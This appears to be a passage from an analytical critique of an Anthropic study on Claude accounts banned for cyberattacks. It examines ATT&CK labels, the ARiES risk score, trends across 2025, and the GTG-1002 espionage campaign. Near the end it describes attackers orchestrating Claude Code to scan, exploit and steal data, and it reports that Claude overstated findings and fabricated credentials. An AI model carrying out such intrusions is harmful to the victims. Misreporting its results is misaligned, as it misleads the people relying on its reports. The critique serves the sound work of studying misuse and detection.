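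Ryan and colleagues got much lower scores from open-weight models, at most 0.22, or 0.32 when the model could look up MITRE's descriptions. These were older and mostly small models, so the scores are a poor guide to how Claude would do. Several of the models' mistakes came from single words. For example, one model assigned the technique Hijack Execution Flow to a sentence that described no technique but contained the words "evade" and "execution". Assigning techniques from summaries carries the same risk, because a summary's wording can decide the label.

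Guru and colleagues publish neither an error rate nor a measure of agreement between labellers. Every observation fitted an existing ATT&CK category, but this is not evidence that the labels are accurate, because Anthropic selected accounts it could map and derived the observations by matching behaviour to the catalogue. Behaviour that did not fit could have been given the nearest label or left out. For the same reason, even the rarest techniques in the data are not new, as Verizon points out in its analysis of how rare the techniques were.

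Mistaken labels would matter most for the rare techniques. Suppose the mapping wrongly assigned each technique to one in 50 of the accounts that had not used it, and missed no account that had. About 16 of the 54 accounts labeled with lateral movement would then be mistakes, and the true share would be 4.6% instead of 6.5%. For malware development, only five or six of the 560 labeled accounts would be mistakes, and the share would fall from 67.3% to 66.6%.

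Missed uses would lower the counts for common and rare techniques by the same proportion. If the summaries left out one in ten uses of each technique, and there were no false labels, the true numbers would be 60 accounts for lateral movement and about 622 for malware. Anthropic could estimate both kinds of error by having two people independently label 100 randomly chosen accounts from the full records and comparing their labels with the published ones.

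## Scoring how dangerous each account was

An ATT&CK label records what an attacker did, but not how serious it was. A student who writes a crude password stealer and never uses it gets the same malware label as a gang that uses one to rob thousands of people. To rank the cases, Anthropic devised the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), which runs from 0 to 100. Most of the study's claims about danger are based on this score, including the claim that the share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%.

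### What goes into the score

An account's score is the sum of its points for threat, vulnerability and impact.

| Part | Points | What feeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0 to 35 | How clear the user's intent is, technical skill, threat intelligence about the user, and attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0 to 35 | How far the model could enable the harm requested, and how risky the interface is |
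| Impact | 0 to 30 | Scores from Anthropic's safety classifiers, and investigators' judgement of the actual or potential consequences of AI's involvement |

Guru and colleagues do not publish how many points each input is worth, so nobody outside Anthropic can recalculate an account's score.

Claude grades the technical skill that counts towards the threat part. It bases the grade on the user's prompts and use of tools, considering the expertise required, the operator's skill, the depth of the capabilities involved, and whether the tools were custom-built or off the shelf. Some of these criteria describe the work more than the person. If the furniture thief cannot program but has Claude write custom malware, the work requires expertise and produces a custom tool, but Claude supplies the expertise. Claude might then overrate the thief's skill.

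In ARiES, vulnerability means what the model and the interface could make possible, not weaknesses in the target's defences, as it does in most risk assessments. The API and Claude Code get the most interface points because they can automate actions. None of the listed inputs concerns the victim's security, so a plan to rob a well-defended bank could get the same vulnerability points as a plan to rob the furniture wholesaler.

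The total combines how dangerous the user is with how much Claude could help. Guru and colleagues introduce ARiES as a way to assess how much AI assistance helped the accounts plan attacks, and they later treat high scores as a sign of "uplift", the extra ability a model gives someone. But up to 35 of the points are for the attacker's own traits, such as intent and skill. An expert gets points for skill even if Claude provides very little uplift by writing a program they could have written in an afternoon, while a beginner who gets a lot of uplift and ends up with a working weapon may get few. A high score is therefore better evidence that a case is worrying than that Claude made a large difference.

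Anthropic sorts the scores into low, medium, high and critical tiers, but it has not published the cut-offs. The line between low and medium is probably fairly close to the middle of the ranking, because 33.5% of the accounts were at medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56.1% were in the second, so the share for the whole year must lie between those figures. The average score was 46.8, so a cut-off of 50 would fit, but so would other numbers. If many scores are close to the average, as they often are, a change of a few points could move a lot of accounts from low to medium.

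### Adding instead of multiplying

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact. Guru and colleagues explain that multiplying works for judging whether a hypothetical attack is likely to succeed, because an attack that lacks any one component will fail, and a single zero makes the product zero. They added the components instead because they wanted to know which cases most deserve defenders' attention, including cases where one component is absent or unclear.

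They give two examples. In the first, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent might accidentally produce an exploit that can spread from computer to computer by itself. The user has no malicious intent, so multiplication gives a risk of zero even though the exploit is dangerous. In the second, someone with obvious malicious intent gets working malware from Claude, but Anthropic has no evidence that anyone has used it yet. Multiplication gives zero again, at the stage when Anthropic would most like to notice the case.

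Suppose the furniture thief's account gets 20 points for threat, 25 for vulnerability and 5 for impact. Adding these gives 50 out of 100, while multiplying them gives about 7. To multiply on the same scale, we first divide each score by its maximum, and 20/35 × 25/35 × 5/30 is 0.068. The table shows this account and some variations, all invented.

| Invented account | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Added | Multiplied |
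|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief with working malware and slight impact | 20 | 25 | 5 | 50 | 7 |
| The same thief with no known impact | 20 | 25 | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| The same thief after copying the customer records | 20 | 25 | 20 | 65 | 27 |
| Beginner who makes a dangerous program by accident | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0 |

Multiplying the scores hides cases about which Anthropic knows a lot but not everything, because it counts unknown impact as no impact. Anthropic often cannot see what people do with Claude's output, so "no known impact" may only mean that the impact happened out of sight.

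Adding the parts of the score together hides which one is missing. The thief and the beginner both score 50, though only the thief is a criminal. Adding also makes real harm less visible in the total. When the thief copies the customer records, the product of the parts quadruples, but their sum rises by less than a third. The consequences of a case can never add more than 30 points, however bad they are. Anyone using the score to decide what to do about an account would need to look at the parts as well as the total.

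The US Department of Homeland Security moved in the opposite direction, from adding to multiplying, when assessing terrorism risk for grants. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2007 report *The Department of Homeland Security’s Risk Assessment Methodology*, the department added up threat, critical infrastructure and population density in the 2004 and 2005 fiscal years. The report called that formula only "risk-like" because it did not depend on probabilities, and the same could be said of ARiES. From 2006 the department multiplied threat, vulnerability and consequence. But it had trouble telling how vulnerability differed from place to place, and by 2007 it was in effect giving everywhere a vulnerability of one. Multiplying still required someone to choose a number in place of the missing information.

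The National Research Council described another problem with multiplication in *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010). Multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence is the wrong way to calculate risk when they depend on one another. For example, terrorists might choose a target because it is poorly defended. The parts of ARiES probably depend on one another too, since skilled attackers are likely to do more damage. Adding the parts avoids the problem of zeros, but a single fact about a case can still earn points in more than one part.

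Guru and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure how concerning a case is and do not predict whether an attack will succeed. An account that scores 60 is not twice as likely to break into a company as one that scores 30. This is reasonable for an early warning system, since investigators would rather look at a case too soon than too late, but it makes the average score a poor guide to how much damage the accounts did.

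### How many accounts rated high or critical

Verizon reports that less than 1% of the 793 accounts in its earlier version of the data (seven at most) were rated high or critical, the top tiers. The rest were rated medium or low, so nearly every account at "medium risk or higher" in that version was at medium risk.

Verizon describes the rating differently than Anthropic does. It says Anthropic used signals such as the number of detection hits, technical sophistication and the platform. ARiES also uses skill and platform, but Guru and colleagues do not list the number of detections as an input, and Verizon does not mention intent or impact. Verizon may have picked a few examples, or Anthropic may have revised the score before publishing its own report. If Anthropic did revise it, the share of high and critical accounts may also have changed.

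If the number of detections counts toward the score, someone who sends crude requests all day and sets off a filter each time could outscore a careful attacker who does more harm with a handful of requests.

### What went with a high score

Guru and colleagues found that lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high-risk account. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832.

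Anthropic reports a gap of 10.5 points between the average scores of accounts with and without lateral movement, but its own averages imply about 10.3. The overall average of 46.8 includes the 54 accounts with lateral movement, which average 56.4. Without them, the other 778 average 46.1 ((832 × 46.8 − 54 × 56.4) ÷ 778). The discrepancy of 0.2 points is too small to affect the conclusion, though rounding does not fully explain it.

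The gap does not depend on a single extreme case either. If GTG-1002, which scored 100, was one of the 54 accounts, leaving it out would lower their average only to 55.6. Wrong labels could even have made the gap look too small, because any of the 54 that had nothing to do with lateral movement and had ordinary scores would have pulled the group's average down.

Still, 56.4 is not an especially high score out of 100, and with so few accounts in the top tiers, most of the 54 were probably at medium or low risk. Looking for lateral movement would also miss most of the accounts that Anthropic was worried about. At least 33.5% of the 832 accounts, or about 279, were at medium risk or higher. Even if all 54 were among them, they would make up less than a fifth of that group.

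Guru and colleagues also list five techniques that were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as among all accounts:

- Remote Services (T1021), using ordinary tools to log in to another machine
- Valid Accounts (T1078.003), getting in with a real account's login details
- OS Credential Dumping (T1003), extracting passwords that an operating system has stored
- Archive Collected Data (T1560), compressing or encrypting stolen files before taking them away
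- Web Shell (T1505.003), planting a script on a web server that lets the attacker run commands on it

Attackers mostly use these techniques inside a victim's network, which fits the finding on lateral movement. But the multiples may be based on very few accounts. Guru and colleagues do not define the highest-risk group, though the figures for remote services give a rough idea of its size. Fewer than 12 of the 832 accounts used them, or at most 1.3%, and three to five times that share is about 4% to 7%. One account in a group of seven would be 14%, so the group must have been larger than the seven accounts in the high and critical tiers of Verizon's version. If it was the top tenth of the ranking, or 83 accounts, no more than about five of them used remote services. Relabelling one or two accounts would then change the multiple considerably.

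The highest- and lowest-risk accounts engaged in the most common activities about equally often. These included defence evasion, resource development and routine techniques such as spearphishing, which is phishing aimed at a particular person. Resource development includes writing malware, so the activity behind the study's best-known figure, 67.3%, probably does little to show how dangerous an account was compared with the others.

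This is partly arithmetic. Because 67.3% of all accounts developed malware, the rate in the highest-risk group could be at most about 1.5 times the overall rate (100 ÷ 67.3), even if every account in that group did it. A technique can be three to five times as common in that group only if it is fairly rare overall.

### Skill and number of techniques

Guru and colleagues used the correlation coefficient, r, to measure how closely skill and the number of techniques each tracked the score. The coefficient is 1 when two quantities rise together in a straight line, 0 when they have no straight-line relationship, and −1 when one falls in a straight line as the other rises. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for.

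Because ARiES includes points for skill, Guru and colleagues removed them before comparing skill with the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, so skill accounts for roughly 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in the rest of the score. For the number of techniques, the correlation was 0.27 and the share about 7%. Several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques, about twice the median.

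Skill could matter more than the low correlation suggests. If Claude's skill grades contain a lot of random error, r will be lower than the true correlation. The choice of accounts could also have lowered r, because beginners who gave up after a few failed requests are probably scarce in the data, and the effect of skill is harder to see without the least capable people.

Guru and colleagues write that no other technique came close to lateral movement in predictive power, but they do not report an r for it, so it is hard to compare with skill. Suppose the scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, meaning that a typical account was about 10 points from the average. A gap of 10.3 points between 54 accounts and the other 778 would then give an r of roughly 0.25, slightly lower than the figures they call weak. If the scores were more spread out, r would be even lower.

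Both descriptions can be fair, because lateral movement may be a good warning sign in the few accounts that have it, but it explains little about the differences among the hundreds without it.

To check whether the ranking depended mainly on skill, Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score and ranked the accounts again. The top six stayed in the same order. Across all 832 accounts, Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.96, where 1 would mean an identical order. They concluded that the high-risk accounts did not rank high merely because of their skill grades.

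That is a fair conclusion, but the two rankings were likely to be similar anyway because they share every other input. If Anthropic had assigned the skill grades at random, and they accounted for 8% of the variation in the total scores, removing them would also leave a correlation of about 0.96. The check shows that the skill grades had little influence on the ranking, but it can't test whether the grades were accurate or whether skill matters in a real attack.

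Anthropic cites as further evidence that skill has become a poor guide to danger that the least skilled accounts averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled 20. That 25% difference is modest but not negligible, and the number of techniques had little to do with the score.

Among ordinary users of Claude Code, those with more expertise do succeed more often. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude rated the expertise each user showed at the task, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or the other way round. A session counted as a verified success if the user achieved the goal and there was firm evidence of it, such as a passed test. Novices' sessions met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28%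 to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. In sessions that ran into trouble, novices reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%.

Attackers may differ from ordinary users, partly because safeguards can interrupt their work. But if the same pattern holds for them, a skilled attacker would get what they wanted from Claude more often than a beginner with a similar ARiES score. The two findings are compatible because ARiES does not measure success.

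In the study of ordinary users, Anthropic checked its classifiers against automatic records of the sessions and the judgements of a strong reference model. It still warned that the classifiers are hard to validate, partly because some sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be taken as correct. Guru and colleagues report no comparable check of the skill grades in ARiES, although attackers have more reason than most users to disguise who they are and what they know.

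### How much the scoring rules explain

Some of the features that Anthropic compared with ARiES are, or may be, inputs to it, so findings about those features may be circular. A finding is circular if the rules for calculating the score already guarantee it. For example, a school that gave extra marks for neat handwriting could not then cite those marks as evidence that neat pupils learn more.

| Feature | Published result | Does it feed the score? |
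|---|---|---|
| Lateral movement | Average score of 56.4, against 46.8 overall | Possibly, mainly through impact |
| Technical skill | r = 0.28 with the rest of the score | Yes, but removed for this comparison |
| Number of techniques | r = 0.27 | Not listed as an input |
| Interface | No statistically significant difference | Yes |

Guru and colleagues' strangest finding is that accounts that used only chat, only the API or only coding agents had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. They concluded that the interface did not affect risk, yet ARiES gives more points for the API and Claude Code than for chat. If the difference were five points, chat accounts would have to average five points more on everything else, such as intent and impact, to reach the same average total.

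That could happen if a chat user has to do something more alarming to attract an investigator's attention. The equal totals would then result from how Anthropic chose and scored the accounts, and would be weak evidence of whether a coding agent makes an attacker more dangerous. The interface may also be worth so few points that it hardly affects the total. The comparison groups were probably small as well. About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, which leaves roughly 166 that used only chat, the API or both, and a real difference of a few points can go undetected in groups of that size.

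The scoring rules could have contributed to the 10.3-point gap for lateral movement. An account that moves through a company's network usually has a real victim, and investigators award impact points for actual or potential consequences. If they gave such accounts ten more impact points than the rest, that alone would produce nearly the whole gap. Claude might also grade the user as more skilled, because the work demands expertise, and this would add points to the threat part of the score.

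Scoring the accounts this way is reasonable, because someone who has broken into a company is more worrying than someone with an untested program. But the high scores of the 54 accounts would then mostly reflect Anthropic's view that lateral movement is serious, and would not be independent evidence that it is a sign of danger.

The problem looks more serious because Guru and colleagues write that lateral movement, credential dumping and web shells "carry the highest per-actor risk weight in our scoring". They may mean only that accounts using these techniques had high scores. But if they mean that the formula gives extra points for using them, the formula itself creates a link between the techniques and high scores.

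The results for skill and the number of techniques are also exposed to this problem, though less so. Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models, so Claude may have judged both how skilled a user was and how harmful the activity was from much the same record. A user who sounds like an expert could get higher marks for both, which would raise the correlation between skill and harm. Long records could also raise the correlation between the number of techniques and harm, since they contain more techniques to label and more evidence of harm.

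Anthropic could test the lateral movement finding as it tested skill, by removing the impact points and any others that depend on the stage of the attack, then recalculating the gap. If most of the ten-point gap remained, circularity would be a much weaker objection. A better test would use something outside the score, such as break-ins that victims or the police later confirmed. Anthropic could then compare how many of the 54 accounts were behind a confirmed break-in with the number among accounts with similar scores but no lateral movement.

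## Comparing the first and second half of the year

Anthropic split the study into two six-month periods and compared the risk scores of the accounts in each. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half to 56.1% in the second, which is about 1.7 times as high.

Most accounts in the first half were low risk. Most in the second half were medium risk, so high- and critical-risk accounts can't have made up more than about 6% of that group. The rise therefore depends mainly on how many accounts were rated medium rather than low.

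The study found that the typical account in the second group scored higher than the typical account in the first. The two groups contain different accounts, and an account's record ends when Anthropic bans it, so the study did not follow individual low-risk accounts as they became more dangerous.

The scores may have changed much less than the share of accounts above Anthropic's cut-off. If the scores in each half followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an increase in the average from about 44 to 50 would be enough to produce the published shares. The average would rise by 13%, while the share above the cut-off rose by 67%. The factor of 1.7 therefore measures the increase in the share of accounts above the cut-off and doesn't show how much more dangerous the accounts were.

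### Could it be chance?

Guru and colleagues do not give the number of accounts in each half in their text. If there were 416 in each, about 139 were at medium risk or higher in the first half and 233 in the second. The standard error of the difference, or how much it would typically vary by chance, is then about 3.4 percentage points, and the difference is between six and seven times that. If nothing had changed between the halves, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in ten billion tries.

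The halves were probably not exactly equal, because no whole number of accounts out of 416 gives 33.5% or 56.1%. But even with 200 accounts in one half and 632 in the other, the difference would be more than five standard errors. Double counting could also make the standard error too small. If the halves were equal and every attacker held four accounts with the same rating, the standard error would double, but the difference would still be more than three times as large.

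This calculation rules out chance, but not a change in how Anthropic found, chose or scored the accounts. If a post office's scales start to read 50 grams too heavy in September, its records will show heavier parcels in the autumn even if their actual weight hasn't changed. Weighing more parcels will only make the false increase look more certain.

### Shifts in technique

Guru and colleagues also report how the use of four techniques changed between the halves.

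| Technique | What it means | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Account Discovery (T1087) | Finding out which user accounts exist | Up 8.9% |
| Automated Exfiltration (T1020) | Copying stolen data out automatically | Up 6.2% |
| Develop Capabilities (T1587) | Building malware and other tools | Down 12% |
| Phishing (T1566) | Tricking someone into letting the attacker in | Down 8.6% |

Guru and colleagues do not say whether these changes are relative or in percentage points. Over the whole year, 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop capabilities. If both halves had the same number of accounts, a relative fall of 12% would take the share from roughly 73% to 65%, while a fall of 12 percentage points would take it from 75% to 63%. The study reports changes in "occurrences", so it could also be comparing raw counts. If so, having fewer accounts in the second half would by itself lower the figures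 for every technique.

The fall in capability development is hard to attribute to chance on either of the first two readings, since it is nearly three standard errors on one and almost four on the other. The increases are less certain. If 40% of all accounts used Claude for account discovery (the actual share is unpublished), a relative rise of 8.9% would be a change from about 38% to 42%. That is one standard error, which chance often produces. A rise of 8.9 percentage points would be between two and three standard errors.

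If the 6.2% rise in automated exfiltration is relative, it amounts to at most about 12 observations. All exfiltration techniques together made up 2.8% of the study's observations, or about 388. Even if all of these were automated exfiltration, a relative rise of 6.2% would mean about 188 observations in the first half and 200 in the second, a difference that a random split could easily produce.

The study also recorded 482 techniques, and Guru and colleagues do not explain why they chose these four. With that many techniques, some will rise or fall by several per cent even if attackers' behaviour stays the same.

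Guru and colleagues interpret the changes as a shift towards work inside a victim's network. All four changes fit that interpretation, but more elaborate malware could produce the same increases, because code gets the same labels as live activity. For example, a program that lists user accounts and uploads files would get both labels that became more common.

Other kinds of tool building seem to have grown. According to Guru and colleagues, more specialised attackers in the second half used Claude to build tools for exploiting software flaws, servers for controlling infected machines, and malware that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. Fewer accounts may have built tools in the second half, but the tools may have been more advanced.

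### What stayed the same

The median account used 16 techniques in both halves. Guru and colleagues report that the most common techniques and how often attackers used them "didn't change much", and call the shift in technique "subtle". In both halves, accounts used Claude much more for the early stages of an attack than for the later ones.

Activity changed little between the two halves, but risk ratings rose substantially. Guru and colleagues write that risk grew mainly among accounts that used Claude for lateral movement, credential dumping (extracting stored passwords) and web shells (scripts planted on a server to run commands). If the halves had equal numbers of accounts, the second had about 94 more at medium risk or higher than the first. Lateral movement alone cannot explain this increase, because only 54 accounts used it all year. Credential dumping and web shells might explain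 more of it, but Guru and colleagues do not publish counts for them.

If the typical account used Claude for much the same things in both halves, much of the increase probably came from something ATT&CK labels do not record. Attackers may have used the same techniques more effectively or let Claude do more of the work. But the score also depends on the model's abilities and on Anthropic's classifiers, and both changed during the year.

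### What changed during the year

The second half begins in or around September 2025. The table lists dates from Anthropic's developer release notes and changes to its policy and detection systems.

| Date | Change | Part of the study |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2025 | Release of Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Just before it began |
| May 2025 | Release of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4; general release of Claude Code | First half |
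| 5 August 2025 | Release of Opus 4.1 | First half |
| 15 September 2025 | New Usage Policy takes effect | Around the boundary |
| 29 September 2025 | Release of Sonnet 4.5 | Second half |
| 15 October 2025 | Release of Haiku 4.5 | Second half |
| 28 October 2025 | Retirement of the Sonnet 3.5 models | Second half |
| November 2025 | Announcement of wider detection and better classifiers | Second half |
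| 24 November 2025 | Release of Opus 4.5 | Second half |
| February 2026 | Release of Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6; new detection probes; retirement of Sonnet 3.7 | Second half |

With this many changes close together, a comparison of two six-month totals cannot isolate the effect of any one of them.

### More dangerous attackers

Guru and colleagues emphasise the explanation that attackers began to use Claude for more dangerous work. They report that more people with low or middling skill used it for live operations, which had previously been the work of a much smaller, high-risk group. Anthropic's investigators have seen the accounts' records, so they may have noticed changes that the published labels don't show. For example, an attacker who used to ask for a script and run it by hand might now let an agent run it and choose the next step. Both cases could get the same labels, although the second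 is more worrying.

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse supports this explanation, since it found highly autonomous attacks among every class of attacker it investigated. But Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, and most of the period the report covers came after the study.

The stable number of techniques does not rule this explanation out, because an attacker can become more dangerous without using more techniques. The continued rarity of late-stage activity is stronger evidence against it, because that activity should have become noticeably more common if a large share of attackers had moved on to working inside victims' networks.

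In its shorter summary, Anthropic describes the rise only as "evidence consistent with" AI helping to make attackers a greater threat. The rise is also consistent with other explanations.

### Better detection

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase. Anthropic had expanded its detection and developed better classifiers by November 2025, according to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), its account of the GTG-1002 operation. In February 2026 it introduced probes, which flag possible misuse by monitoring a model's internal activity as it writes a response. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was also expanding its ability to block malicious traffic.

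Better detection could raise the share at medium risk by catching careful attackers whom the older systems missed, or by raising the scores of accounts that Anthropic would have caught anyway. Scores could rise because results from the safety classifiers count towards the impact part of the score. If a new classifier rates the same conversation higher, the account gets more points.

If the two halves had equal numbers of accounts, there was about one account at medium risk or higher for every two at low risk in the first half, and about five for every four in the second. For detection alone to explain this change, Anthropic's chance of catching the more serious accounts would have had to rise about 2.5-fold relative to its chance of catching low-risk ones. That is a large improvement, though not an impossible one if the new classifiers targeted serious attacks.

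The probes cannot explain much of the difference between the two halves, because they were introduced only weeks before the study ended. The classifiers had longer to affect the results, but Anthropic did not say exactly when it put them into use. Some improvements could also have lowered the scores, because blocking an attacker sooner leaves less harm to score and a shorter record to study.

Guru and colleagues cite the growing number of accounts that asked for work inside networks as evidence against the detection explanation. But better detection of such requests would also find more of these accounts. If Anthropic had a good malware classifier in the first half and added a good classifier for network intrusion in the second, account discovery would become more common in the data and malware development less common, even if attackers behaved as before.

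### More capable models and wider use of Claude Code

The vulnerability part of an account's score depends on the model and the interface. Suppose the furniture thief asks Sonnet 3.7 in April for a program that searches a network, and gets one that keeps crashing. In December, the thief asks Opus 4.5 for the same program and gets one that works. The thief's aim and techniques are unchanged, but the December account should score higher if Anthropic judges each account by the model it used.

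This would be a real increase in danger, since the thief now has a working program. But it would come from a better model, not from the thief becoming more ambitious or skilful. The better model could also raise the thief's skill grade, if Claude attributes the improved code to the thief.

When Anthropic retired the Sonnet 3.5 models in October 2025, requests for them began returning an error. Anyone using them through Anthropic's API, including attackers, had to switch models, whether or not they were looking for a newer one.

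More capable models are one of the more plausible explanations, because they would explain why scores rose while the techniques and the number of techniques hardly changed. However, the study does not report which models the accounts used.

Claude Code also spread during the year. Anthropic reported in its February 2026 funding announcement that the tool's weekly active users had doubled since 1 January. Because Claude Code only became available to the general public in May 2025, the share of accounts misusing it was probably lower in the first half of the study than in the second. Under Guru and colleagues' scoring rules, a move from chat to Claude Code would automatically raise scores.

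This effect was probably small. About 80% of all the accounts misused Claude Code, so if each half of the year had the same number of accounts, the share could have risen by at most 40 percentage points, from 60% to 100%. Even then, using Claude Code would have to add 15 more points to an account's score than using chat to raise the average by six. If it did, accounts that used only coding agents would probably have scored clearly higher than those that used only chat, but they did not. Claude Code may still have mattered less directly, by helping attackers finish work that they could not have completed in a chat.

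### A different selection of cases

The study includes only accounts with enough detail to analyse, and the kinds of accounts that qualified may have changed. More use of coding agents would have left more accounts with long records. The new Usage Policy also came with guidance on prohibited uses of agents, which could have led reviewers to look more closely at cases involving them.

The increase in bans may matter more. Anthropic's bans of all kinds more than doubled from the first half of 2025 to the second. If cyber bans grew too, and the investigators had time to document only about 400 cases in each half of the study, they may have had to be more selective in the second half.

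Suppose Anthropic banned 1,000 accounts for cyber misuse in the first half and 1,680 in the second, and 13.9% were at medium risk or higher in both. Suppose also that investigators documented every account in that 13.9% and added low-risk accounts until they had 416 for each half. They would have 139 accounts at medium risk or higher in the first half and about 233 in the second. These numbers match the ones implied by the published percentages, even though the average banned attacker would be no more dangerous than before.

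A change in workload could produce the entire result, as it does in this example. Real investigators would not sort cases this neatly, and Anthropic has not said that it documents the most serious ones first. To judge how likely this explanation is, readers would need to know how many accounts Anthropic banned for cyber misuse in each half of the year and how it decided which ones to document.

### Data that could separate the explanations

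More than one of these explanations is probably right. Anthropic could estimate how much each contributed by publishing further comparisons from its own records.

| Explanation | Expected result if it were the main cause |
|---|---|
| More dangerous attackers | The increase also appears among accounts that used the same model in both halves |
| Better detection | The increase shrinks when one unchanged detector searches for misuse in both halves |
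| More capable models | Points for the model's abilities rise most, and the increase shrinks among accounts that used the same model |
| Different selection | The increase is smaller in a random sample of all cyber bans |

Anthropic's most useful first step would be to publish the average threat, vulnerability and impact scores for each half. If most of the increase came from vulnerability, better models would be the likely cause. An increase in impact would be harder to interpret, because it could come from worse attacks or from more sensitive classifiers. To tell these apart, Anthropic would have to rescore every account with the same version of each classifier. Reviewers should not know which half an account came from, since they might expect the later ones to be worse.

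Comparing accounts that used only Sonnet 3.7 in each half would hold the model constant. Anthropic offered the model through its API from just before the study until 19 February 2026. If these accounts also became riskier, better models could not be the whole explanation. The comparison would be imperfect, because people who keep using an old model may differ from those who upgrade.

The test with an unchanged detector would have to cover a sample of all Claude use, not just the 832 accounts. Anthropic had already caught those accounts, so searching them again would not show which accounts the earlier systems missed.

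Monthly figures would help too. A sudden jump just after a new classifier was introduced would suggest better detection, while a steady climb would be harder to attribute to any single change. With about 70 accounts a month, each monthly share would have a standard error of roughly six percentage points, so only a large jump would be distinguishable from random variation.

### Shares and numbers

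The rise from 33% to 56% in the share of accounts at medium risk or higher doesn't necessarily mean there were more such accounts, although Help Net Security presented it alongside the claim that more attackers are using AI. If the first half had 521 accounts and the second 311, each would have had about 175 at medium risk or higher. The share would then have risen only because there were fewer low-risk accounts, perhaps because beginners gave up or filters stopped them before they left much of a record.

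If each half of the year had the same number of banned accounts, the number at medium risk or higher rose from about 139 to 233. But to estimate whether more people were using Claude for cyberattacks, Anthropic would need to measure misuse the same way in both halves, including among accounts it had not banned, and identify accounts with the same owner.

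## Recognising attacks that the model carries out itself

Guru and colleagues argue for judging attackers by how much of an attack the model runs by itself. Their main evidence is GTG-1002's espionage campaign.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the fullest account of the case. The company detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful break-ins. Over ten days, it traced the operation, closed the accounts it found, and alerted affected organisations and the authorities.

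The group had built a framework around Claude Code that split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate instances of Claude. It also connected Claude to ordinary security-testing tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. The table shows how people and the model divided the work.

| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations and started the framework |
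| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Gave general direction |
| Getting in | Found and tested weaknesses, then wrote code to exploit them | Approved the move from looking to attacking |
| Moving through the network | Collected login details and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the login details and authorised access to the most sensitive systems |
| Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
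| Keeping records | Documented the whole attack | Used the records to resume work or hand over to other teams |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, meaning the individual steps of the attacks, and that people did the rest. A shorter summary with the same title says that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. If each of the 30 targets counted as one campaign, people made at most about 180 such decisions. The number was probably much lower, since most of the attacks failed and may never have reached the later decisions.

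Anthropic based the 80% to 90% figure on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, so it could be a share of actions, of time or of something else. The full report gives times for two examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, breaking in and looking around, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours on a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. The human share of the time was between 1% and 14%. Anthropic's overall estimate of the human share may be higher because it includes choosing targets and starting each campaign.

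Because Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude, the human share of the whole operation was probably larger than 10% to 20%.

The attackers may have spent a lot of time checking Claude's work, because it frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have login details that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers had to verify everything it reported, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But Anthropic detected the campaign about two weeks before it released Sonnet 4.5, so older models made these errors, which are a poor guide to how often a current model would make them.

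### Criticism of the disclosure

The main complaint about the November disclosure was that outsiders could not check it. When security companies describe a hacking campaign, they usually publish indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the internet addresses an attacker used, the names of its servers and digital fingerprints of its files. Any company can then search its own records for the same attacker. Anthropic published no indicators, sample commands or log extracts.

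Anthropic wrote in November that it had notified authorities and industry partners and shared information with affected organisations "where appropriate". Guru and colleagues do not address the criticism directly, but they write that the company regularly shares technical indicators with partners in government and industry. This does not help a company outside those groups, or a researcher who wants to test Anthropic's account. There can be good reasons to withhold indicators, since publishing them may identify a victim or warn the attacker to change servers, but Anthropic gives no reason in either report.

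Indicators would prove less than some critics assumed. The group relied on widely available testing tools, so fingerprints of those files would also match files on honest security testers' computers. Internet addresses would be more useful and could help a victim confirm a break-in, but they could not show that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. To support that figure, Anthropic would have to define what it counted and publish data such as the number of actions Claude took between human instructions.

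Anthropic's summary also greatly overstated the operation's speed. It first described "thousands of requests per second", which Anthropic corrected the next day to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". The speed matters because Anthropic treats it as proof that the model was working autonomously. Several requests a second is still far too fast for a person typing, so the corrected figure shows automation. But a simple script that sends Claude a thousand documents to translate could be just as fast. A series of actions in which each depended on what the previous one had found would be better evidence of autonomy. Anthropic describes such sequences but has not published any records of them.

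MITRE has added the campaign to ATT&CK, but it cites Anthropic's report for every technique it lists, so the entry is not independent confirmation. MITRE is more cautious than Anthropic about who was responsible. It refers to a "likely China nexus" actor, while Anthropic has "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind the attacks.

The published criticism gives no reason to doubt that the campaign happened. But the campaign is the study's most important example, and the account of it depends on Anthropic's interpretation of records that nobody else can examine.

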